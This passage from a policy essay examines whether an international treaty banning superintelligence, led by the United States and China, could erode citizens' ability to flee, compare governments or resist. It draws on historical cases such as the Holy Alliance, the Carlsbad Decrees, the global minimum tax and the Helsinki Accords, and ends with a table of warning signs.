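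Foreign defeat supports the old argument because it removes governments, whereas these attacks would enforce one rule and leave governments in place. A tyrant who obeyed the rule would have nothing to fear from them, while an elected government whose voters rejected the rule might be bombed. That government could withdraw lawfully on twelve months' notice, but it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Its people could use voice to replace their rulers, but they could not free their country from the ban by voting. Of the two governments that could change the ban for everyone, only the American one answers to voters.

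The limits on force might not hold either. Scher and colleagues mention the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after its government obstructed weapons inspections. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, but a little over four years later the United States invaded and overthrew him, largely on the ground that he was hiding forbidden weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles. The invasion ended a tyranny, but it also shows how a strong state can use a suspected breach to justify removing a government. The UN Security Council probably could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent.

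### Who could defeat the coalition

The body itself would be easy to defeat because it would have no soldiers or taxes and would collapse if the Council's members stopped paying and sent the inspectors home. Defeat would be harder to bring about if the United States and China turned oppressive together and used the treaty to control everyone else. They accounted for roughly half of the world's military spending in 2024, and no plausible alliance of other states could conquer either of them. Russia, France, India and the other nuclear powers could probably deter an attack on themselves, which would let them refuse demands and shelter fugitives, but they could not remove the American or Chinese government.

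A quarrel between the two is more likely to end such an arrangement. Something similar happened in occupied Germany after 1945, when the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed the country through a council that could act only unanimously. The Soviet delegation walked out in March 1948, Soviet forces began blockading the western half of Berlin that June, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states. The split happened without any outside power defeating the four occupiers, and it gave East Germans the freer neighbour to which millions of them later moved.

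A rough calculation shows how strong this check could be. Suppose each leading member has a constant yearly chance *w* of breaking with the coalition, independently of the others. With *n* leading members, the chance that they all stay for *T* years is

(1 − *w*)^(*nT*).

If *w* is 2%, a two-member coalition has about a 30% chance of lasting thirty years. Adding a third member whose departure would also break it up lowers the chance to about 16%. Adding powerful members therefore makes both a lasting joint tyranny and a lasting ban less likely.

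A split would probably end the ban too, and the race would resume. For anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody, that is a terrible way to get rid of an oppressive coalition. American and Chinese leaders who shared that belief might tolerate a lot from each other to avoid a split, so *w* could be much lower than their rivalry on other subjects would suggest.

Some ways of protecting the ban would weaken this check further. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each of the two countries permanently disable the other's chip clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Their draft uses neither against withdrawal, though it allows remote shutdown when inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing. Finke would make withdrawal easier by requiring four months' notice instead of twelve, partly so that members could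 respond in time if an outsider started to catch up. Finke also argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Easier withdrawal would make the ban more fragile, but it would also make it harder for any coalition to hold its members against their will.

### The missing comparison

Under the treaty, people in free and unfree countries could still learn about each other. Newspapers could report how people live abroad, and a citizen could compare her own government with a neighbouring country's. But she could not see a country that had built advanced AI.

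People living under most other prohibitions can compare their country with one that allows what theirs bans. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear. Germans can compare the two countries' electricity prices, emissions and safety records, and judge whether their government chose well. The comparison is imperfect, since the countries differ in other ways and a serious accident in France could harm Germans too. But most of the gains and losses from each choice fall on the country that made it, so a neighbour's experience is useful evidence about both choices.

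Whether a worldwide AI ban would save more lives than it lost depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how likely it would be to cause extinction, and nobody could observe either number. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year, but building it carries a 10% risk of extinction, the figure that Scher and colleagues use to argue that even a fairly low risk is unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from building it is 800 million lives, so a ban that eliminated the risk would save more lives in expectation than it lost for about 130 years. If the risk is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million lives, and the ban would lose more lives than it saved after about sixteen months. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would make extinction far worse.

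A successful ban would hide both numbers, because no country would have the medicines that would reveal the lost 6 million or suffer the disaster that would reveal the danger. Thirty years without a disaster would not show whether advanced AI was deadly or harmless, since people would expect the same result from a working ban in either case.

They would have partial evidence. Existing AI models would stay in use, and developers could keep building specialised systems for medicine or driving. The body would test the medium-sized models it allowed and hold a review conference with all members every three years. But the draft gives the body's director-general explicit power to publish detailed test results only where doing so might reduce the risk of extinction. The public would therefore be more likely to hear from the body about dangers than about benefits.

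Under a global ban, voters would have no country with advanced AI to look at, so they would find it hard to judge between the interested parties trying to persuade them. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, regardless of its purpose, and warns that others might spend money to keep a limit after AI had become safe.

Plan A would leave people better informed. As Axios describes it, companies in several countries would scale up slowly over perhaps a decade or more, so people could compare each year's AI with the previous year's. They still could not see what would have happened in a country that moved faster or slower. Letting some countries move faster would provide that comparison, but other governments would fear that those countries would use their lead against them, and the deal is supposed to remove that fear.

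### Three kinds of authority

The results change if the authority has the same task but more power than the draft allows, such as its own police who could search buildings and arrest people in any member country. States would still keep their borders and armies, unlike under a world state.

| Pressure | Treaty body | Body with its own police | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit from an oppressive government | Survives | Survives, except for people the body wants to arrest | Gone |
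| Exit from the ban | Almost gone | Gone | Gone |
| Foreign defeat of a national tyranny | Survives | Survives | Gone, since no other states exist |
| Force against the authority itself | A split between its leading members, or refusal by nuclear powers | The same, and governments could expel its police | Only mutiny or rebellion |
| Comparison between governments | Survives | Survives unless the police also control the news | Gone, except with the past |
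| Comparison of life with and without advanced AI | Almost gone | Gone | Gone if the world state keeps the ban |

The treaty body would remove these pressures only on the subject of AI. By itself, it could at worst impose a mistaken AI policy that nobody can escape and few people can check, whereas a world state could impose an inescapable tyranny. Critics who argue directly from the first danger to the second overlook most of the table.

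A mistaken ban could still be a catastrophe. If the figure of 6 million lives a year were right and the risk of extinction were negligible, the ban would kill more people than most tyrannies have. But the people it harmed could criticise it, move to a better-governed country and, in democracies, vote. Two governments could repeal it quickly without giving up their own power, whereas a tyrant who restored his subjects' freedom would probably lose power.

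Under the draft treaty, each government punishes researchers in its own territory, and nothing obliges other governments to hand over suspects. Someone facing a false charge could therefore flee to a country that did not believe it. If the body had its own police with authority everywhere, that person would have nowhere to flee, like Gibbon's Roman knight. At first this might affect only a few thousand AI researchers, but the number would grow if the police could arrest people for more offenses.

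### How a mistaken ban could grow into a tyranny

The best objection to this distinction is that the first danger could turn into the second. If AI became cheaper to build, as Barnett expects, the body would need wider powers to stop it. Those powers would be hard to refuse, because nobody could point to a country that had done without them and come to no harm. Inspectors could cite any secret projects they found as a reason for more authority, and if they found none, they could argue that their authority was working or that the projects were well hidden.

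China's travel rules show how quickly controls on AI researchers can spread. They reached some executives' families within months, and Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people covered to grow. China acted alone to protect its technology, and did not believe that a mistake would kill everyone on earth. Governments that did believe this might go further, and with more public support.

Still, a persuasive argument would not be enough to give a treaty body its own police. Dozens of governments would have to knowingly agree to let foreign officers arrest their citizens. Scher and colleagues did not even propose an independent intelligence service for their body, because making one strong enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented. The body would depend on what member states chose to tell it.

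The new powers would more probably grow inside the member states, through the national agencies that enforce the research rules. Independent courts could limit what such an agency did, but a dictator could use one to watch and jail scientists who opposed him, and call this compliance with the treaty. The scientists could still flee abroad, unless other governments accepted his explanation and sent them back.

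## How governments acting together could weaken the pressures while borders remain

Governments sometimes send fugitives back to the rulers they fled, and some have agreed with one another in advance to do so. Such an agreement can leave a dissident almost as trapped as Gibbon's Roman knight, even though borders remain and there is no world state. Critics of an AI ban can therefore accept that nation-states would survive it and still worry that those states would cooperate against people who want to leave. Whether they are right to worry depends on how easily governments can cooperate in this way and how long their cooperation lasts.

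### Governments as a cartel

Firms in a cartel agree not to undercut one another, so customers gain nothing by switching. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Brennan and Buchanan applied this idea to governments. In their account, as in the simple model of emigration, competition for residents limits how much each ruler can take for himself.

All the rulers would gain by forming a cartel and agreeing on one high tax rate. Brennan and Buchanan, writing about states inside a federation, expected those states to ask the central government to run the cartel. It would collect a uniform tax, share out the money and pay less to any state that taxed its people too lightly. Small states would get more per head, because even one of them could break the cartel by cutting taxes to attract residents. Brennan and Buchanan also thought that a few governments could collude much more easily than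 many.

An example shows why. Suppose *n* equal countries each collect 1 at the agreed rate. One of them cuts its rate by a fifth, which draws in a tenth of every other country's tax base. It now collects

0.8 × (1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)).

With two countries that comes to 0.88, so cheating loses money and the cartel needs no enforcer. With four it comes to 1.04, and cheating is slightly profitable. With twenty it comes to 2.32, so only a penalty of more than 1.32 would deter cheating. Benson (1990) argues that governments have the same incentives to collude as firms do, but that they generally fail because the costs are high, as most private cartels do. An AI agreement between the United States and China would begin with two members, the number at which collusion is easiest, but it would still have to bring in dozens of smaller countries, any of which might profit from staying out.

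### What happened to the global minimum tax

In his Cato Institute essay, Somin gives the global minimum tax as an example of governments suppressing competition. The plan came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and would make large multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earned them. In a statement from the OECD (2025), the organisation's head described the original aim as "multilaterally agreed limitations on corporate tax competition", which is close to a definition of a cartel. About 140 governments had endorsed the plan when Somin wrote. He expected it to fail without a world government, or at least an international body powerful enough to coerce countries.

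The tax has survived without either, because its designers made undercutting pointless. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. That country collects €5 million, and the country where the parent company is based can then collect the missing €10 million. The company saves nothing, so the low-tax country might as well raise its rate and collect the €10 million itself. The European Union adopted the rules in 2022 and Britain in 2023, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

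President Trump then withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax deal in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax to American companies. A year later, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a "side by side" arrangement. EY (2026) explains that other countries no longer charge American groups top-up taxes on profits earned outside their borders, in recognition of America's own minimum tax. American groups still owe any top-up tax a country charges on profits earned within its borders. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) called the exemption a major win for American companies.

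Several low-tax countries have profited from an agreement meant to restrain them. Ireland expects the OECD's top-up corporate tax to bring in €5 billion in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) cites a Financial Times report that fewer than 10% of multinationals in Guernsey were leaving because of the higher tax. Speck also wonders whether countries will start competing through subsidies and lax regulation instead.

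Somin was wrong that the tax plan needed a world government, though nobody could make the strongest country obey. An AI coalition could use similar methods, and the draft treaty already includes one by limiting chip sales to non-members. Washington and Beijing could also exempt themselves, as Washington did with the tax plan.

### The alliance against revolution after 1815

The most thorough attempt to remove these outside pressures by agreement came after Napoleon's defeat. The monarchs of Austria, Prussia and Russia formed the Holy Alliance in September 1815, and Austria's foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, spent the next three decades persuading rulers that a revolution against one of them endangered them all.

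Metternich began with the German Confederation, a league of 39 states. Milestone Documents' *Carlsbad Decrees* notes that they ranged from the Austrian Empire to four free cities. A professor who offended one German prince could usually find work under another. In March 1819 a student murdered the conservative playwright August von Kotzebue, and Metternich used the killing to close this escape route.

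Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Carlsbad Resolutions* (1906) shows how the governments of the German Confederation acted together to suppress dissent. Every government promised to dismiss teachers who spread doctrines hostile to public order, and no other member state could then give them a post in a public institution. No university could admit a student whom another had expelled at the government's prompting. Newspapers and other short periodicals needed official approval before they were printed. The Confederation's assembly could suppress a publication in any state, without appeal, and its editor could not run a similar one anywhere in the Confederation for five years. A joint commission of seven men in Mainz investigated revolutionary plots in all the states. The decrees remained in force until 1848, according to Infoplease's *Carlsbad Decrees* (2025).

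A dismissed professor could still move to another German state, but the same ban applied there, so he had to leave the Confederation to teach again. The theologian Wilhelm de Wette, whom Berlin dismissed in 1819, found a chair at Basel in Switzerland. The radical lecturer Karl Follen also taught there until Prussia demanded his surrender. Basel refused twice, then gave way, and Follen escaped to the United States, where he taught German at Harvard.

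Metternich's allies also agreed to use force. In 1820 army officers in Naples made their king accept a constitution, and the three monarchs met at Troppau in Austrian Silesia to decide how to respond. According to *Congress of Troppau*, in their protocol of 19 November they declared governments that came from revolution illegitimate and threatened them with sanctions, including armed intervention. Austrian troops occupied Naples in March 1821 and restored the king's absolute power. After another congress, at Verona in 1822, a French army did the same for the king of Spain. In 1849 the tsar sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary.

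Foreign armies here helped the monarchs, the opposite of what Gibbon and Somin expect. The Spanish liberals already held power and lost it because a neighbour invaded. Subjects who hoped for foreign help against one of these monarchs were more likely to see foreign troops arrive to support him.

### Why the alliance did not last

Britain had helped defeat Napoleon but would not join a campaign against revolutions. In a state paper of May 1820 (*Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*, The Age of George III), the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, wrote that the wartime alliance was never meant as "an Union for the Government of the World". In a circular of January 1821 (*HC Deb 01 February 1821 vol 4 cc283-6*, Hansard), he rejected the Troppau principles as contrary to Britain's fundamental laws and warned that less well-meaning monarchs might use them to interfere in other countries far more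 often.

The same circular accepted that Austria might have reason to act in Naples, provided it took no territory. British dissent therefore did nothing for liberals who stayed in Naples, but it mattered much more to those who got out, because for most of the century British governments had no legal power to expel foreigners. Giuseppe Mazzini plotted Italian unification from London. Karl Marx and the Hungarian leader Lajos Kossuth also found refuge there, as did Metternich after revolution drove him from Vienna in 1848.

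Switzerland was easier to bully than Britain, which had the world's strongest navy and a sea around it. A small country beside powerful neighbours could shelter people only until those neighbours cared enough to stop it. Under pressure from the great powers, Switzerland restricted refugees and the press in 1823, and it tightened its rules again in 1836 after exiles had launched an attack on Savoy from its territory. Mazzini left for London soon afterwards.

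The members also disagreed about which rebellions to suppress. *Congress of Troppau* describes Metternich looking for a principle that would let Austria intervene but keep Russia's army at home. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman sultan, Metternich regarded them as rebels like any others, but Russia went to war on their side. In 1830 the French overthrew their king and the Belgians broke away from the Netherlands, and the alliance reversed neither revolution. Austria, Prussia and Russia drew closer again and agreed in 1834 to hand over people accused of treason or rebellion. But in 1833 Belgium had banned extradition for political offences, and other liberal states later copied its law.

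The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 ended the alliance. Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies only a few years after Russian troops had saved it in Hungary. The alliance had lasted almost forty years and destroyed several constitutional governments, although it could not prevent the revolutions of 1830 and 1848. It was weak because a strong country would not join and its members wanted one another's influence and territory.

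### How governments pursue exiles today

Many governments still help one another, though few announce it as openly as Metternich's allies did. In *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the human-rights group Freedom House, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) count 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments physically attacked, detained, abducted or deported critics who had gone abroad. That brings the total since 2014 to 1,375, and at least 54 governments have taken part. Tens of millions of refugees live abroad, so leaving still works for most people who manage it. Governments mainly pursue those who go on criticising them, but the count does not measure how many others keep quiet out of fear.

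Most of these governments needed help from the country where the exile was living. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said the deportation had saved his country from Chinese retaliation, and promises of Chinese investment followed. If each man counts as one incident, these men account for most of the year's 48 deportations, so the annual total is weak evidence of a trend.

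Thailand has also let Vietnamese police into its detention centres to press refugees to go home, and the two countries have been negotiating an extradition treaty. Kenya helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024 and return him to face trial. Kenya and Thailand kept their own borders, courts and armies, but these did not protect Besigye or the Uyghurs.

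Interpol lets a government pursue people in more countries. Its 196 member countries use it to circulate Red Notices, which are requests to find and detain a wanted person. Interpol cannot arrest anyone itself. Its rules forbid political cases, but its staff generally presume that a member's accusation is reasonable. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan link 11 of the 2025 incidents to Interpol. A team of 45 reviews more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, about one per person per working day, as well as a second type of alert. Interpol added checks on Russian requests after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it still approved 90% of them, according to leaked documents.

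Democracies protect some exiles and deport others. Interpol withdrew the notices it had issued against two Salvadoran human-rights lawyers in Spain, and Spain granted both asylum. The United States has barred entry to Thai officials involved in the Uyghurs' deportation. But its immigration officers deported a Russian dissident, whom Russia promptly arrested, and sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan say that democracies rarely if ever directly help foreign security services hunt critics, but that their immigration systems can still hand those critics over.

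When governments target exiled journalists, they also make it harder for people at home to compare their country with freer ones, because these journalists often report what the domestic press cannot. Freedom House has counted 124 incidents against exiled journalists since 2014, committed by 26 governments.

### What an AI coalition could do

A coalition led by the United States and China would already have a joint system for finding violators, which Metternich's allies had to build. How much that system intruded on people's lives would depend on what it tracked. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports building the means to restrain AI development, but concentrated power is among his main worries about such restraint. Like Barnett, he expects better algorithms to undermine chip controls. He calculates that if the leading projects paused, a secret project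 with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years at the recent rate of progress.

Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects would quickly become much scarier than chip monitoring. A dictator could learn little about his opponents from a shared list of chips, but a shared list of people with AI expertise, their employers and their travels would help him find any of them who fled. Officials might also treat a member country's accusation as reasonable by default, as Interpol does. China could then report a dissident engineer as a suspected violator, and a border guard in a third country would have no way to tell whether the suspicion was honest.

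The coalition could also use the draft treaty's restrictions on chip sales to press countries that sheltered violators. It would have a legitimate reason to do so if a country were hosting a forbidden laboratory, but the danger is that people could be called violators for their political views. Basel gave up its lecturer because Prussia called him a revolutionary, and Thailand gave up the Uyghurs for fear of China. A country that depended on the coalition for electronics might find it just as hard to protect a scientist whose only offence was to argue publicly that the ban was a mistake. A rule like Belgium's, which barred extradition for political offences, would let the country refuse without breaking the treaty.

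The most serious possibility is that Washington and Beijing would stop criticising each other, and stop sheltering each other's dissidents, to protect the deal. Suppose a government values the deal at *D*, gains *A* from sheltering a dissident, and thinks that doing so has a probability *x* of wrecking the agreement. It will shelter her only if

*A* > *xD*.

In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of human extinction is 10% if two rival countries both hold back and 50% if one of them rushes ahead. Anyone who believed those figures would put *D* so high that even a tiny *x* would justify turning the dissident away.

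But the other government would lose the deal as well. A threat to abandon it over one dissident is hard to believe from leaders who think that doing so might kill everyone, so *x* should be very small. In the situation Carlsmith describes, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, which gives both a reason to put up with insults. The threat is more believable from leaders who doubt the danger, because they have less to lose. If Chinese leaders feared superintelligence less than American leaders did, they could demand silence as a condition of staying in, and American leaders could do the same if they feared it less.

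### Arms control beside the Helsinki Accords

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in the 1970s. They signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons in May 1972, when either could have destroyed the other. In 1975 President Gerald Ford gave in to the temptation to keep quiet when he declined to meet the exiled novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, partly to avoid offending Moscow before a summit in Helsinki.

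The Helsinki summit led to open criticism of communist governments. Thirty-five countries signed the accords on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union accepted commitments on human rights, family reunification and the flow of information in return for recognition of Europe's postwar borders. Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to record violations, and Czech and Slovak dissidents cited the accords in their own manifesto, Charter 77. The accords also gave foreign governments an agreed text to quote in their complaints, but they did not make dissent safe. The Soviet government jailed many of the Moscow group's members, and the rest disbanded it in 1982.

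The United States pressed the Soviet Union on emigration and dissent while still reaching further arms control agreements with it. Congress tied Soviet trade privileges to freer emigration in a law that took effect in January 1975. President Jimmy Carter infuriated the Kremlin by writing to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1977, yet he and Leonid Brezhnev signed a second arms agreement in 1979. The Soviet Union let more than 50,000 Jews emigrate that year, a record at the time. After relations collapsed over the invasion of Afghanistan, Jewish emigration fell below 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s. It rose again as the two sides returned to arms control. In this case, leaving was easier when the rival governments were cooperating.

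Other agreements between ideological enemies had uglier results. While Stalin's pact with Hitler lasted, Soviet police handed German communists who had sought refuge in the Soviet Union over to the Gestapo. In 1945 Britain and the United States agreed to return Soviet citizens whom they found in territory they had liberated or conquered. They sent back about two million, some at gunpoint, partly because they wanted their own freed prisoners back from Soviet-held areas. Governments were evidently more willing to block escape when they shared an enemy or held each other's people than when they signed a treaty about missiles.

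An AI ban would resemble the wartime bargains in giving China and the United States a common enemy in anyone secretly building superintelligence. It would also need continuous information about people to last, whereas satellites could count missile silos without anyone monitoring the engineers. But like the parties to the missile treaties, the two countries would remain rivals. They would compete in trade, weapons and ideology, and each would have reasons to welcome defectors from the other. Rivalry alone does not guarantee a refuge, as Orwell's three blocs illustrate, but it gives at least one government a motive to provide one.

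### Signs that the outside is closing

Governments that stopped sheltering one another's opponents would rarely announce it. Outsiders would have to infer it from what those governments did, and some of the same actions could be ordinary enforcement of the ban.

| What to watch | Ordinary enforcement | The outside closing |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Dissidents from coalition countries win protection as often as before | Their approval rate falls while other applicants' rates hold steady |
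| Extradition | Requests concern forbidden training runs and come with evidence | Requests concern criticism of the ban, with no exception for political offences |
| Records on researchers | Inspectors keep them for checking compliance | Police in the researcher's home country receive them |
| Sanctions | They fall on laboratories and their sponsors | They fall on countries that admit people |
| Official criticism | Each leading power still condemns the other's abuses | Both fall silent after signing |

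Each sign needs a baseline from before the treaty. The American deportations to Russia and Iran happened without any AI agreement, and in 2025 the Trump administration began cutting off money for Radio Free Asia, which broadcast news to China and North Korea. If such things continued after a treaty, the treaty would probably not be the cause. Suppose that before signing, the United States approved 60% of asylum claims from Chinese applicants and 60% of those from everyone else. A later fall to 40% for Chinese applicants alone would be much more suspicious than the same fall for both groups, which would suggest a general tightening.

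Safeguards can also fail gradually, without attracting attention. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates on which powers expire. Repeated extensions of the expiry dates, secret annexes about individuals, or a mandate that spread from training runs to general political extremism would be early warnings that the safeguards were failing. The draft treaty's two-member Executive Council would make such changes easier to agree on and harder for other countries to stop.

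The clearest test would be a case in which Washington and Beijing both wanted a fugitive returned for something she had said. If France or India could take her in without losing access to chips, she would have the kind of refuge that the Italian revolutionary Mazzini found in London.
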